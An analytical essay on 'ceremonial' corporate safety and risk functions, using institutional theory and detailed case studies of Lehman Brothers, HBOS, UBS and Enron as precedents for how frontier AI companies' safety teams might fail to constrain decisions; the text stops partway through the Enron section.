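# Ceremonial risk and safety functions in banking, at Enron and at Boeing as precedents for AI labs

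## What makes a safety function ceremonial

A safety function is the people, rules and committees a company uses to find and limit the dangers of its own work. Banks have risk departments, aircraft makers have engineers who check designs against safety regulations, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems have safety teams. Some of these functions stop or change things the company wants to do. Others are ceremonial, meaning that they look right to outsiders but don't change the company's important decisions. Three well-documented cases of functions that failed to restrain their companies are bank risk management before the 2008 financial crisis, the ethics code and risk control group at the energy trader Enron, and Boeing's delegated safety oversight of the 737 MAX airliner.

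The existence of a safety function doesn't prove that it is more than ceremonial. A company can show a new director, a regulator or a journalist a staffed safety team, a published framework and a board committee that keeps minutes, even if none of them has ever delayed or changed a product.

A frontier AI company, which builds the most capable general models, typically has most of the following safety functions. In its safety framework, the company publishes rules for which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as help with biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. The framework includes capability thresholds, which are levels at which the company must add stronger safeguards or halt. A head of safety is supposed to look after the framework and argue for it among the executives. Testing teams measure what a new model can do and try to break its safeguards before release.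 A board committee is supposed to oversee the executives' safety decisions. Outside assessors check the company's tests and claims, and some, called embedded assessors, work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. Reporting channels are meant to let staff take a concern past their own manager without losing their jobs.

### Why organisations adopt structures that change little

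The standard account of ceremonial structure comes from a sociology paper, *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977). Close studies of organisations had repeatedly found broken rules, decisions that nobody carried out, and inspections too vague to coordinate anything. These findings cast doubt on earlier theorists' assumption that organisations have departments, procedures and job titles because these are good ways to coordinate complicated work. If the formal structure does not run the work, something else must explain why organisations keep building more of it.

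Their explanation begins with ideas from outside the organisation about what a properly run organisation has, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. These ideas come from laws, courts, professional schools and public opinion. Meyer and Rowan call them myths, whether or not they are true, because people take them for granted as the rational way to do things without checking whether they work in the case at hand.

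An organisation that adopts the departments and practices expected of it gains legitimacy, whether or not they improve its work. Legitimacy brings loans, customers, staff and some protection from blame, while an organisation that leaves out the expected parts looks negligent. Safety is one of Meyer and Rowan's examples. They argue that organisations come to need safety rules and safety departments, and that a No Smoking sign helps to fend off a charge of negligence even if no one enforces it. They make a similar point about economic forecasts. Perhaps nobody reads or believes the forecasts, but they reassure investors beforehand, and after a failure managers can cite them to show that they decided prudently. A risk report can also reassure investors and later help managers defend their decisions.

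The structures that outsiders expect an organisation to have are general, so they can conflict with its particular work. A safety inspection can hold up a delivery that customers are waiting for. A university that hires a Nobel laureate gains prestige but gets less teaching for its money. The organisation could refuse the outside expectations, cut itself off from the people who would notice the mismatch, admit that its structure does not fit its work, or promise reform. Meyer and Rowan consider these only partial solutions. Promising reform, for instance, concedes that the present arrangements are no good.

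So organisations decouple, letting a lasting gap open between their formal structure and what people actually do. Meyer and Rowan describe how this happens. Managers delegate to professionals and stop checking their work. Goals become vague, or the organisation counts activity instead of results. Hospitals, for example, treat patients and try to ignore their cure rates. Inspection becomes a ritual. Staff solve the real problems among themselves, often against the rules, and value colleagues who are good at it. People assume good faith all round, because a thorough inspection would signal distrust and might reveal something embarrassing.

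Outsiders such as accrediting bodies, trustees and government agencies accept credentials and vague goals at face value because doing so is more stable than checking. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say* (Ramoglu, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen) argues that policymakers often promote a practice while silently expecting organisations to adopt it only as a ceremony. If that is right, a regulator's satisfaction with a company's safety structure is rather weak evidence that the structure does anything.

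Meyer and Rowan's paper is a theoretical argument that offers propositions to test but no data, and they do not claim that it applies equally to all organisations. Where customers can easily judge the output, an organisation has to keep its work consistent with its formal structure. Anyone can inspect a car, and a court can condemn it, but it is much harder to show that a school produced a defective graduate. A safety function is probably more like the school than the car factory, even inside an engineering company, because its output is accidents that do not happen, which nobody can count. The theory also does not require bad faith. Meyer and Rowan call the confidence people show in a decoupled organisation "in no way fraudulent".

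### Why the structures look the same everywhere

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so similar. They called this tendency institutional isomorphism and attributed it to three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from the law and from anyone the organisation depends on, as when a restaurant puts up a hygiene notice because the city requires one. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. For example, a firm that doesn't know what a good remote-work policy looks like copies its largest competitor's. Normative pressure comes from the professions, as when accountants who took the same courses set up the same month-end procedures wherever they work.

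The pressures often occur together. *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) retells the case of WNET, a New York public television station that DiMaggio and Powell watched. The station relied on government funding, which the Reagan administration had slashed, so it had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. Consultants then advised it to replace its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down organisation, and it ended up looking like any other broadcaster.

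In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture with the same title as the 1983 paper, Powell (2023) summarised the model as a set of conditions under which organisations converge. Where competition is fierce and rewards performance, it is enough to make organisations in the same niche converge. Elsewhere, organisations in a well-structured field may still converge if they share a regulator, cannot tell in advance what success looks like, or employ members of an organised profession.

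Both halves of this scheme apply to frontier AI. The companies compete hard on what their models can do, so their research and products might well converge because certain methods win. On safety, though, an outsider can hardly tell a careful company from a lucky one, so competition does little to favor the careful ones. The conditions for copying are all present in safety work: there are only a handful of companies, staff move between them, success is hard to measure, and the law increasingly sets requirements. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. A company's claim that its framework matches its competitors' is therefore very little evidence that the framework works.

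Matching structures are not necessarily empty, since good practices spread through the same channels. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations in an industry to look similar on paper but differ a good deal in practice, so two AI companies with near-identical frameworks might behave quite differently when they release a model. Organisations may also differ on paper. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, argues that the pressures DiMaggio and Powell described can make institutions diverge as well as converge. His examples come mostly from states. After the Second World War, the United States pressed its own kind of democratic institutions on Germany and Japan. Colonial powers had at least as much force available, but they gave their colonies institutions quite unlike those at home because they had no interest in making the two alike. By the same reasoning, a powerful regulator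 or investor will produce real safety functions only if it wants them and has the capacity to follow through.

### Two kinds of decoupling

Policy-practice decoupling occurs when a rule exists but people do not follow it, as with an unenforced No Smoking sign. In means-ends decoupling, people follow the rule, but it does not produce the intended safety. For example, every employee in an office might take and pass the yearly course on fraudulent emails, then go on clicking the links as often as before.

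Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that means-ends decoupling has become more prevalent and more consequential than policy-practice decoupling. Demands for accountability and transparency have pushed organisations to do what their policies say, but the gap has moved to whether those practices achieve their goals, which the demands do not address. When it is unclear whether the means serve the ends, they expect internal structures to grow more complex, the organisation to stay in a state of perpetual reform, and resources to drift away from its core goals. Frequent revisions to a company's safety framework may therefore mean that the company is learning, or that it cannot tell whether its rules work.

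The two gaps require different evidence. An investigator with access to the files can usually detect policy-practice decoupling by checking whether the company did what its framework required, such as running a test before release. Means-ends decoupling is harder to detect because the files will show that the company ran the test. The investigator has to know whether the test detects the danger at all, and with new technology the company itself may not know. Research on corporate social responsibility faces the same difficulty. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls on researchers to move from studying whether companies carry out their programmes to studying what the programmes do for the environment and society.

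### Whether a ceremony can become real

It may still be worth pressing companies to adopt safety structures, even when they do so for show. Employees can appeal to a written rule, and even a ceremonial safety department has to hire people, who may believe in the work. Meyer and Rowan allow for this, observing that staff who commit themselves to the façade also commit themselves to making things work out backstage.

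*The Myth Incarnate* (Hallett 2010) documents such a change at an urban elementary school in the United States. Accountability was official policy, but teachers had long had wide freedom in their classrooms. A new principal enforced the policy by watching lessons and insisting on common procedures, and practice came to match it. The change was painful for the teachers, who lost their sense of how their work was supposed to go and organised against her.

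One school isn't enough to tell how often this happens, but it suggests that the hopeful reading depends on someone with authority being willing to act. The paper policy made the principal's campaign easier to justify, but it had changed little until someone with authority over the teachers chose to use it and put up with the fight. Meyer and Rowan's argument also implies that if adopting a structure is enough to win legitimacy, adopting it relieves the pressure that might have made it real. A young company with a ceremonial safety function may still develop a working one, but anyone who expects this should be able to say who will force the change.

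### The working test

Whether a safety function is ceremonial has to be judged from the company's decisions, because organisation charts and policies cannot settle it. A safety function constrains a company if some important decisions come out differently because of it. A decision is important here if it makes the company give up something it cares about, such as revenue, a launch date or a lead over a competitor. The test requires only some decisions to change because even a strong safety function loses arguments, and one that won every argument would in effect be running the company.

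The clearest evidence that a safety function is more than ceremonial is a decision it made that stopped, delayed or changed something the company wanted, and that nobody reversed. The opposite is an override, where management goes ahead against the function's advice or exceeds a limit the company had set.

The test depends on what would have happened without the function, which no one can observe directly, so counting refusals can mislead. A very effective function could show few refusals because engineers who expect a strict review may drop a dangerous design before anyone sees it, while a ceremonial one could record many refusals on minor matters. Companies can also credit safety for a delay that had another cause, such as a shortage of computing power or an unfinished product. Documents from before the decision help. If they show that the business side had a date and the safety function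 objected for a stated reason, and the date then moved, the evidence is much stronger than any account the company gives afterwards.

### Three failures that look alike

After a disaster, outsiders tend to see only that the company had a safety function and the harm happened anyway. At least three different histories can lead to that outcome.

Sometimes nobody meant the safety function to constrain decisions. It wrote reports and ran training but had no part in the decisions that mattered. The record then shows few refusals and few overrides, because no one asked for its approval. This need not be planned. *Faking It or Muddling Through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. It found that firms under identical pressures decouple policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where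 parts of a firm respond locally, without coordination, the gap can be intentional or can emerge without anyone intending it. A safety team may thus end up without power because each department made its own arrangements and none included it.

In other companies, the risk or safety function sees the danger and objects, but someone decides to go ahead anyway. Its warnings remain in the files. Overruling it is the plainest form of policy-practice decoupling if the company's own rules gave it the final say, but if its role was only to advise, everyone may have followed procedure fully.

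A safety function can also have real power and misjudge the danger. It may examine a product it has the power to stop and approve it in good faith, perhaps because its methods cannot detect the fault. Such a function may easily pass the working test, with a list of refusals that held, and still fail to prevent a catastrophe because the checks it carries out do not achieve their purpose.

These failures need different remedies. More authority would have helped the people who objected and were overruled, but not those who looked and saw no problem. They needed better methods or a second opinion from someone with different assumptions. If a function was never meant to constrain decisions, it needs a role in them before more authority or better review can help.

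Real cases are seldom so clear-cut. Staff who lose every argument stop raising objections, and after a few years their files look like those of a team that never had any. A function that cannot get information from the business will misjudge risks, and whether to call that an error or a quiet override is partly a matter of judgment. An investigator who reads only the final approval will miss all this, which is a reason to ask for drafts and earlier correspondence too.

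### Comparisons already drawn for AI

In *What Today's AI Companies Can Learn from the Fall of Enron*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, Winecoff (2024) attributes much of Enron's collapse to its culture, not just to a few dishonest people. She notes that Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million in 2000 alone for audits she calls largely ceremonial, and that the two firms' staff celebrated birthdays and took holidays together. She fears that AI companies could buy similarly ceremonial audits from the growing AI audit industry, a practice she calls "audit washing".

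Her argument about internal teams comes close to the working test. She writes that risk teams at AI companies often lack the authority to make crucial changes, so they work with the product teams that welcome them instead of the ones that most need them. Such a team could make many improvements and still have no effect on the company's riskiest product. Her remedies are mostly ones that companies would carry out themselves: turning principles into specific practices, protecting internal critics, counting risk work in promotions, keeping auditors independent and giving risk teams authority in proportion to the danger. These remedies depend on leaders who want to be restrained, and by her own account Enron's leaders did not.

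The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, concluded instead from Boeing that self-regulation is not enough and that AI companies need binding commitments with enforcement. Its *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) appeared in the week that Boeing agreed to plead guilty to fraud over the 737 MAX, in a deal that a judge later rejected. The piece argues that executives very likely mean what they say about safety, but that they take shortcuts when a launch date is near, and shortcuts they meant to take once become habits.

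The diagnosis is plausible and fits the idea that decoupling can emerge without anyone planning it. But the Boeing case supports the remedy less well than the piece suggests. Boeing was already subject to binding safety rules and a federal regulator that could ground aircraft, and that regulator had delegated part of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Anyone who cites Boeing to argue for AI legislation also has to say who would do the checking and who would pay them.

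## Bank risk management before 2008

A bank makes money by taking risks, so its risk function was supposed to manage them rather than eliminate them. It was meant to measure how much the bank could lose, compare that with a limit the bank had chosen, and make someone senior decide what to do when losses might exceed the limit. Lehman Brothers, HBOS and UBS all had such a function in 2007. By the end of 2008, Lehman was bankrupt, HBOS had needed a rescue, and UBS had written off more than any other bank in the first months of the crisis.

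### How the controls were meant to work

The chief risk officer (CRO) ran the risk function and was meant to be independent of the traders and lenders whose positions the function measured. Merrill Lynch had no CRO, according to press coverage cited in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011).

A risk limit is the most loss or exposure a bank allows itself. Banks set limits for single transactions, trading desks, divisions and the whole firm. A manager could usually allow a desk to exceed its limit, but a breach of the firm-wide limit was supposed to go to the top executives.

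Many limits were based on value at risk (VaR). A portfolio's VaR is the smallest loss that it has at most a chosen chance of exceeding over a set period. For a one-day 99% VaR, the chance is 1% and the period is one day. Suppose a bank works out what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each of the last 500 trading days. The six worst losses are $40 million, $25 million, $18 million, $14 million, $12 million and $10 million. Losses exceed $10 million on five days out of 500, or 1%, so the one-day 99% VaR is $10 million. A desk that holds this portfolio and has a VaR limit of $12 million is within its limit.

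If the worst day had cost $400 million instead of $40 million, the VaR would still be $10 million. VaR is a threshold that losses pass with a fixed frequency, and it doesn't measure how far past it they go. It also depends on which 500 days the bank used, so it will be low if those days were calm. Calculating it requires daily price changes, which an office block or a private loan doesn't have.

Stress tests were meant to cover the extreme losses that VaR leaves out. Risk staff picked a disaster and calculated what the bank's current positions would lose in it. Lehman ran 13 or 14 such scenarios, some historical, such as the 1987 stock market crash, and some that its risk managers made up.

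At the top of this structure, a risk committee of the board reviewed limits, breaches and stress results. Lehman's committee generally met twice a year and saw what management chose to show it.

### How Lehman's limit moved

Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The bankruptcy court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why it had failed and whether anyone might be liable. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) drew on more than 250 interviews and about 35 million pages of documents, so Lehman's risk function is unusually well documented.

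Until 2006 Lehman mostly bought mortgages and loans to package and sell on, which its staff called the "moving" business. That year it went into "storage", using its own money to hold commercial property, private equity stakes and leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already carry a lot of debt. These assets were hard to sell in a downturn. By one measure, Lehman's less liquid assets doubled from $86.9 billion at the end of 2006 to $174.6 billion in early 2008.

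Lehman's main control was a firm-wide "risk appetite" limit, the amount the firm could lose in a year from market moves, defaults and one-off events and still make an acceptable profit. Staff calculated every day how much of the limit the firm was using. Lehman told its regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that the limit was a "binding constraint" that it could not exceed under any circumstances.

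At the end of 2006, Lehman's management raised the limit from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion. The chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, had argued for $2.6 or $2.7 billion. Lehman also changed the formula, and Valukas found that the old formula would have given a figure several hundred million dollars lower.

The firm soon used up the new room under its limit. In May 2007 it committed to a $22 billion joint purchase of Archstone, an apartment company. Its share included about $2.3 billion of bridge equity, an ownership stake that it hoped to resell quickly. Lehman's risk managers told Valukas that they had minimal input into the decision. Lehman normally added a deal to its risk calculation as soon as it made the commitment, but it left Archstone out until August, for the stated reason that staff could not get a stable number for it. Antoncic said she "hit the roof" when she learned of the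 omission. If Lehman had counted the deal from the start, it would have been over its limit for much of the summer.

On 7 September 2007 management raised the limit to $3.5 billion, which was not enough. In January 2008 management raised the limit again, to $4 billion, and backdated the increase to 3 December.

Lehman's average daily usage in September 2007 was $3.7 billion. Holding that figure still shows what the increases did:

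| Firm-wide limit | When it applied | Usage of $3.7 billion would be |
|---|---|---|
| $2.3 billion | Fiscal 2006 | $1.4 billion over |
| $3.3 billion | From the start of fiscal 2007 | $0.4 billion over |
| $3.5 billion | From 7 September 2007 | $0.2 billion over |
| $4.0 billion | From 3 December 2007 (approved 14 January 2008) | $0.3 billion under |

When Lehman raised its risk limit, positions that had breached it became compliant without the firm selling anything. According to Valukas, the last increase eliminated every excess over the firm-wide limit from 3 December onward, including any in the six weeks before anyone approved the increase.

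Higher earnings let a bank absorb higher losses, so a growing bank can have good reason to raise its risk limit. Lehman's formula therefore started from projected revenue, which meant that an optimistic forecast also raised the limit. For 2008 Lehman used a revenue forecast of $21 billion, 9% more than in 2007, despite the credit crisis. Outside analysts expected about $19.2 billion, and management itself told the board that its figure was "very aggressive". Valukas's financial advisers calculated that the previous year's assumptions would have produced a limit of about $2.5 billion.

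Lehman disregarded other limits more openly. It had a ceiling on the size of any single leveraged loan, but management stopped enforcing it in late 2006 because the firm was losing deals over it. Antoncic and Alex Kirk, who ran the credit business, wanted to keep the ceiling, but Richard Fuld, the chief executive, and two other senior executives overruled them. By July 2007 Lehman had committed to about 30 deals that broke the ceiling on potential losses, some by a factor of six. On 24 of the largest, it had committed roughly $10 billion more than the rule allowed. Lehman eventually exceeded its concentration limits, which cap the risk in one line of business, by 70% in commercial property and 100% in leveraged loans.

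In July 2007, some Lehman executives began to doubt that the firm could fund everything it had promised. One of them, Ian Lowitt, wrote to a colleague, "this is why one has concentration limits and overall portfolio limits."

### What Lehman's stress tests left out

When Lehman set up its stress tests in about 2005, it applied them only to assets it traded, such as shares and bonds. The staff did not think a short-term market shock was a sensible test for property and private equity stakes, which didn't trade freely. These investments were also a small part of the firm. The SEC knew they were excluded, and the exclusion did little harm at that point.

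Lehman then moved its money into these assets without changing the tests. Until late 2007 the tests also omitted, apparently by accident, leveraged loans that Lehman had promised but not yet paid out. Internal auditors had advised the firm to address the main risks in its portfolio, including illiquidity and concentration, but Lehman took no significant steps to include the property and private equity stakes in the tests until 2008.

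That year the risk staff ran experimental tests that included the missing assets. One scenario produced a loss of $9.4 billion, of which only $2 billion came from the positions Lehman had been testing regularly. Another produced a loss of $13.4 billion, of which $2.5 billion came from those positions. In both scenarios, the regular tests left out about four-fifths of the loss. The staff ran these experiments long after Lehman had bought the assets, and nobody showed the results to senior management.

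Lehman ran stress tests every month, as the SEC required, and the results went to the people who were supposed to see them. The tests still did not limit the firm's risk-taking, and nobody needed to break a rule for that to happen. This is a clear case of means-ends decoupling, in which an organization carries out a policy that does little to achieve its purpose.

### The CRO and the board

Lehman announced on 20 September 2007 that Christopher O'Meara, its chief financial officer, would replace Antoncic as CRO. Press reports later said that Lehman had removed her for opposing its growing holdings of risky assets. Valukas found no evidence linking her replacement to the limit breaches of the preceding months or to what the board had heard about them. Her case is therefore weaker evidence than people often claim.

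The evidence is better for Michael Gelband, who ran the fixed income division, not a risk function, and had opposed many of the leveraged loans. He lost his post in May 2007, partly, according to Valukas, because he was not growing the business aggressively enough. Kirk told Valukas that Gelband's successor, Roger Nagioff, moved slowly against the same loans because he thought Gelband had lost his job partly over them.

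Valukas testified to Congress in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (2010) that Lehman's risk function reported to the head of a business line in 2006 and 2007, although SEC rules required it to be independent.

Lehman's management told the board in January 2007 that it was raising the firm's risk limit and taking more risk, and the directors agreed that Lehman had to do so to compete. But they did not get a clear account of how much risk the firm had taken on. On 11 September 2007 the board's risk committee was told that Lehman was within its limit. This was true of the average for August, but Lehman was $97 million over the limit on the day of the meeting and had been over it on all but one business day that month.

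The full board first learned of a breach on 15 October. O'Meara, still the chief financial officer, had told his staff to take the limit off the chart that directors usually saw, because he preferred to explain the excess in person. He told the directors that the firm had been over the limit by an average of $200 million in September. On the day of the meeting it was over by $769 million, or 22%. He blamed market conditions and did not say that the firm had generally been over the limit since signing the Archstone deal in May.

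In January 2008 the risk committee saw a worst-case stress-test loss of $3.2 billion. Early drafts of the presentation had included a new "Credit Crunch" scenario with a loss of $3.99 billion, but the final version left it out. The papers disclosed for the first time that the tests excluded property and private equity, but none of the directors Valukas asked remembered noticing this.

Several directors told him they would have wanted to know more about the breaches. But none said that knowing would have changed their views, so better reporting alone might not have restrained Lehman.

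### No legal fault

Valukas looked for "colorable" claims, meaning ones with enough credible evidence that a court could find for the plaintiff. Over risk management he found none, against either the executives or the directors. Lehman was a Delaware company, and Delaware's business judgment rule protects honest business decisions unless they are grossly negligent, which here meant reckless or irrational. The executives had exceeded the limits because they expected to make money. The limits were the company's own and had no legal force, so management was free to override them. Directors had even stronger protection, since the law let them rely on what management told them. (Valukas did find colorable claims over a separate matter, an accounting device that made Lehman's debts look smaller at the end of each quarter.)

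So a lack of legal fault is weak evidence that a safety function worked. Valukas told Congress that Lehman's models had measured the risk accurately and showed it was too high, but that "management decided to adjust the risk limits to adapt to business goals".

For the most part, Lehman's executives overruled its risk staff, who had seen the danger, measured most of it and objected in writing. The stress tests look more like a misjudgment. The risk limits were arguably never meant to be binding, because management had always kept the right to raise or waive them, whatever it told the SEC.

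In early August 2007 Nagioff, Kirk and Lowitt, none of whom worked in the risk function, finally stopped new leveraged loans and property deals for the rest of the quarter because they feared that Lehman would run out of cash to fund them. Lehman had signed another $25.4 billion of leveraged loan commitments since Nagioff first warned Fuld at the end of May.

### HBOS and the dismissed head of regulatory risk

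HBOS, a British bank created in 2001 by the merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland, survived the crisis only through a takeover by Lloyds TSB and a large injection of public money. In February 2009 Paul Moore, its former head of group regulatory risk, told a House of Commons committee that he had warned the board that HBOS was growing too fast and that its controls had not kept up with its sales culture. He said that the chief executive, James Crosby, had dismissed him for this in late 2004, and that the bank had then given the top risk job to someone who had never been a risk manager.

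HBOS answered that the accountancy firm KPMG had investigated Moore's allegations and found no merit in them. KPMG was also the bank's auditor, which makes its finding less convincing but doesn't show it was wrong. Crosby, by then deputy chairman of the UK's financial regulator, denied the claim and resigned from that post the same week.

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of both Houses of Parliament, examined the collapse of HBOS in *An Accident Waiting to Happen* (2013). It judged the group risk function a central weakness. The function had low status compared with the lending divisions, and its successive directors had little experience of risk work and could expect their next promotion to come from elsewhere in the bank. The commission concluded that HBOS had designed the function that way. Regulators also criticised the bank's risk controls in their own report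 in 2015.

These findings support Moore's account of a weak risk function more than they support the idea that he foresaw the collapse. His warnings were mainly about selling to retail customers, but the biggest losses, about £25 billion between 2008 and 2011, came from lending to companies, much of it on commercial property. The commission's findings also did not settle why he lost his job.

Of the three banks, HBOS came closest to having a risk function that was never meant to constrain the bank. If Moore's account is right, he was overruled and then removed. But even with more people like him, the risk department would still have faced divisions that controlled their own risk staff and could act without its consent.

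### UBS and the positions that seemed to carry no risk

By April 2008 UBS, the largest Swiss bank, had written off $37.4 billion in nine months, more than any other bank up to then, according to the Associated Press' *UBS will write down $19 billion* (2008). On 18 April UBS published a report to its shareholders explaining the losses. Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs* noted that this was an overview of a report UBS had already given to its regulator. UBS attributed the losses mainly to three businesses, one of which was the desk that dealt in collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a pool of debts, here mostly American mortgages, that a bank cuts into slices. The owners of the lowest slice take the first losses, and the owners of the top slice are paid first.

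UBS kept many of the top slices. Rating agencies gave these slices their highest rating, and the desk bought protection against losses on them. In many cases the protection covered only the first few per cent of any fall in value, because past prices suggested that a larger fall would not happen. The bank's systems then treated the position as fully hedged and entered its risk as zero. The position used none of the desk's VaR or stress limits, so the desk could buy billions more without exceeding them.

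These positions could grow without anyone raising a limit or ignoring a warning from the risk department, because the risk department was using the same numbers as the desk. UBS admitted that its reliance on VaR had proved "inappropriate", according to the trade press summary *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. It also admitted that its market risk staff had not sufficiently "challenged" the CDO desk as its holdings grew, Lanka Business Online reported.

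UBS is the clearest of the three cases of a mistaken risk function, though someone could have caught the mistake. The bank's own analysts were warning about subprime mortgages in 2007 while its trading teams were asking for higher limits. The account also comes from the bank, which had reasons to prefer blaming bad measurements to blaming executives who would not listen. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission (2008) did its own investigation but left out the losses of the first half of 2008.

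A UBS director who asked whether the bank was within its limits could truthfully have been told yes, so it would have been more useful to ask which large positions used none of the limit, and why.

### Keeping records and asking questions

*The Risk Management of Nothing* (2009), by Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, offers a general explanation for controls like these. Power argued that risk management had come to follow "the logic of the audit trail", meaning that organisations arranged the work so that an auditor or regulator could later check that it had been done. This favours work that leaves a record, such as an approved limit or a signed report, and crowds out questions that don't fit on a form, such as what happens to one bank if all the others try to sell at once. Power also thought that risk appetite should come from a continuing argument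 about what the organisation is willing to do, and objected to treating it as a single number.

He had earlier described how such systems grow. As Mikes summarises it, experts first find a way to count something, then managers use the count for control. When a crisis discredits the numbers, the experts respond by counting more things, so measurement spreads into areas that need judgment.

Lehman partly fits Power's argument. It used its risk system to impress investors, rating agencies and regulators. When the SEC learned that the firm was over its risk limit, it checked the audit trail, asking whether staff had properly reported the excess to their superiors, but did not question the business decision itself. However, anyone who read Lehman's daily reports from the autumn of 2007 could see that the firm was taking more risk than it had said it would. UBS fits the argument better, because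 its records showed compliance but not the danger.

Mikes tested Power's account inside banks and found that it held for only some of them. She studied two in detail, under the invented names Fraser Bank and Goethebank, and interviewed 53 risk staff at five others over roughly a decade. Risk staff at Fraser Bank believed in measurement. They kept extending it to new kinds of risk and combined the results into totals, even after crises in which others in the bank had attacked their methods. Risk staff at Goethebank also measured risk but didn't trust numbers to settle large strategic questions. They gave top management scenarios of what might go wrong and their own opinion of new dangers.

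The measurers became a distinct and independent group of experts, but they had little to offer when the discussion turned to things that nobody could measure. The sceptics worked closely with the business and tried to influence its decisions, but this made their own position less distinct. Independence and influence, which outsiders tend to want together, may therefore be hard to combine. Seven banks are too few to show how common either type was.

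A more sceptical risk department might well have helped UBS, where someone needed to question a figure of zero. It is less clear that Lehman lacked sceptics. In 2007 Antoncic told two colleagues that the firm was making too many leveraged loans and needed limits on them. When one replied that he liked all the deals under consideration, she told him that he could like one or another, but not all of them at once. Lehman's executive committee went ahead with many of the deals.

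## Enron's ethics code and risk control group

Lehman's management raised or ignored the firm's own limits. Enron's board voted to exempt the chief financial officer from the ethics code, then relied on special controls to keep his deals fair. Enron, a Houston company that had moved from pipelines and power plants into trading energy contracts, was the seventh-largest public company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001.

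Most of the evidence comes from two investigations. Powers, Troubh and Winokur's *Report of Investigation* (2002), written for Enron's board, examined the company's deals with partnerships that its own employees ran. The investigators could not compel anyone to talk, and several of the main participants refused. Winokur had chaired the board's finance committee during the events, so only Powers and Troubh made the report's judgments on the board. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) drew on subpoenaed documents and interviews with 13 directors.

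### What Enron had on paper

Enron's code of ethics listed the company's values as respect, integrity, communication and excellence. The code barred employees from profiting from a business that dealt with Enron unless the chairman and chief executive found that this did "not adversely affect the best interests of the Company". Employees certified in writing that they complied.

Rick Buy, the chief risk officer, ran the Risk Assessment and Control group (RAC). RAC had to prepare an approval sheet for every deal that used Enron's capital. The business unit, the lawyers, RAC and senior management all had to approve it before any money moved.

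In 2001, Enron's board had 15 members and five committees. Its finance committee approved the largest deals and oversaw risk management. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the audit committee, was a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school. Arthur Andersen audited the accounts, and the law firm Vinson & Elkins advised on deals and disclosures.

### How the board set the code aside

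Enron's trading business needed a good credit rating, so its executives wanted to report less debt and steadier profits. One way to do this was to move assets into a special purpose entity, a separate company set up for a particular deal. Enron could leave such an entity out of its accounts if an independent investor controlled it, supplied at least 3% of its assets and kept that money at risk, but such investors were hard to find.

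On 18 June 1999 Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, offered to run a partnership, LJM1, that would do business with Enron. He made the offer to Kenneth Lay, the chairman and chief executive, and Jeffrey Skilling, the president. Directors received the papers by fax three days before a telephone meeting on 28 June. The one-hour meeting also covered a stock split, a new company jet and a power plant in the Middle East. The finance committee, which would normally have reviewed the proposal first, had not seen it. The board ratified a finding that Fastow's role would not harm Enron.

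A month earlier, Benjamin Neuhausen of Andersen had written "Conflicts galore" and asked why any director in his right mind would approve the scheme. David Duncan, who led the Enron audit, replied that he agreed and had made the board's approval a condition of accepting the scheme. The auditors were relying on the directors to examine the conflict, but several directors later said they had expected Andersen to review the deals.

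In October 1999 the board approved a second, much larger partnership, LJM2, and a year later it approved a third, which never became active. Two directors later argued that they had "applied" the code, not waived it, although all three proposals included a request for a waiver. They were right that the code allowed exceptions, and Enron broadly followed its procedure for making one. But that procedure required little more than the agreement of a chief executive who already supported the deal.

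### One deal in numbers

LJM1's first deal involved shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company. Enron had bought 5.4 million of the shares for $10 million in March 1998, and by May 1999 they were worth about $300 million. Enron had counted the gain as income but had agreed not to sell before the end of the year, so it would have to report a loss if the price fell.

The usual protection is a put option, which gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price later. The seller of the option charges a fee and bears the loss if the price falls. A put on so large a holding would have been very expensive, if Enron could have found a seller at all. Fastow's partnership provided one instead, in three steps that Powers and colleagues reconstructed:

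1. Enron gave LJM1 3.4 million of its own shares. They had a market value of $276 million, or about $168 million after a discount because LJM1 could not sell most of them for four years. LJM1 promised to pay $64 million in return.
2. LJM1 put 1.6 million of these shares and $3.75 million in cash into an entity called Swap Sub. It had raised the cash by selling other Enron shares from the same batch.
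3. Swap Sub gave Enron the right to sell it all 5.4 million Rhythms shares at $56 each in June 2004.

If Rhythms shares fell to $20 by 2004 while Enron's stayed at their 1999 price of about $81, Swap Sub would owe Enron $36 a share, or $194 million. It would have about $134 million, nearly all of it in Enron shares, leaving it $60 million short. If Enron's share price also halved, the shortfall would be about $126 million. Swap Sub would pay Enron from assets that Enron had supplied, so Enron was in effect insuring itself.

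Swap Sub also failed the 3% test on its first day. It had about $84 million in assets and a $104 million liability from the option it had sold. Andersen admitted in 2001 that it had been wrong to approve the structure, and Enron cut its reported 1999 profit by $95 million.

Enron ended the arrangement in spring 2000, after Rhythms' share price had fallen. By then the options were worth $207 million to Enron. It gave them up, paid about $27 million in cash and took back Enron shares that its accountants valued at $234 million, without a discount for the restriction on selling them. With that discount the shares were worth about $161 million, so Enron lost more than $70 million on the exchange.

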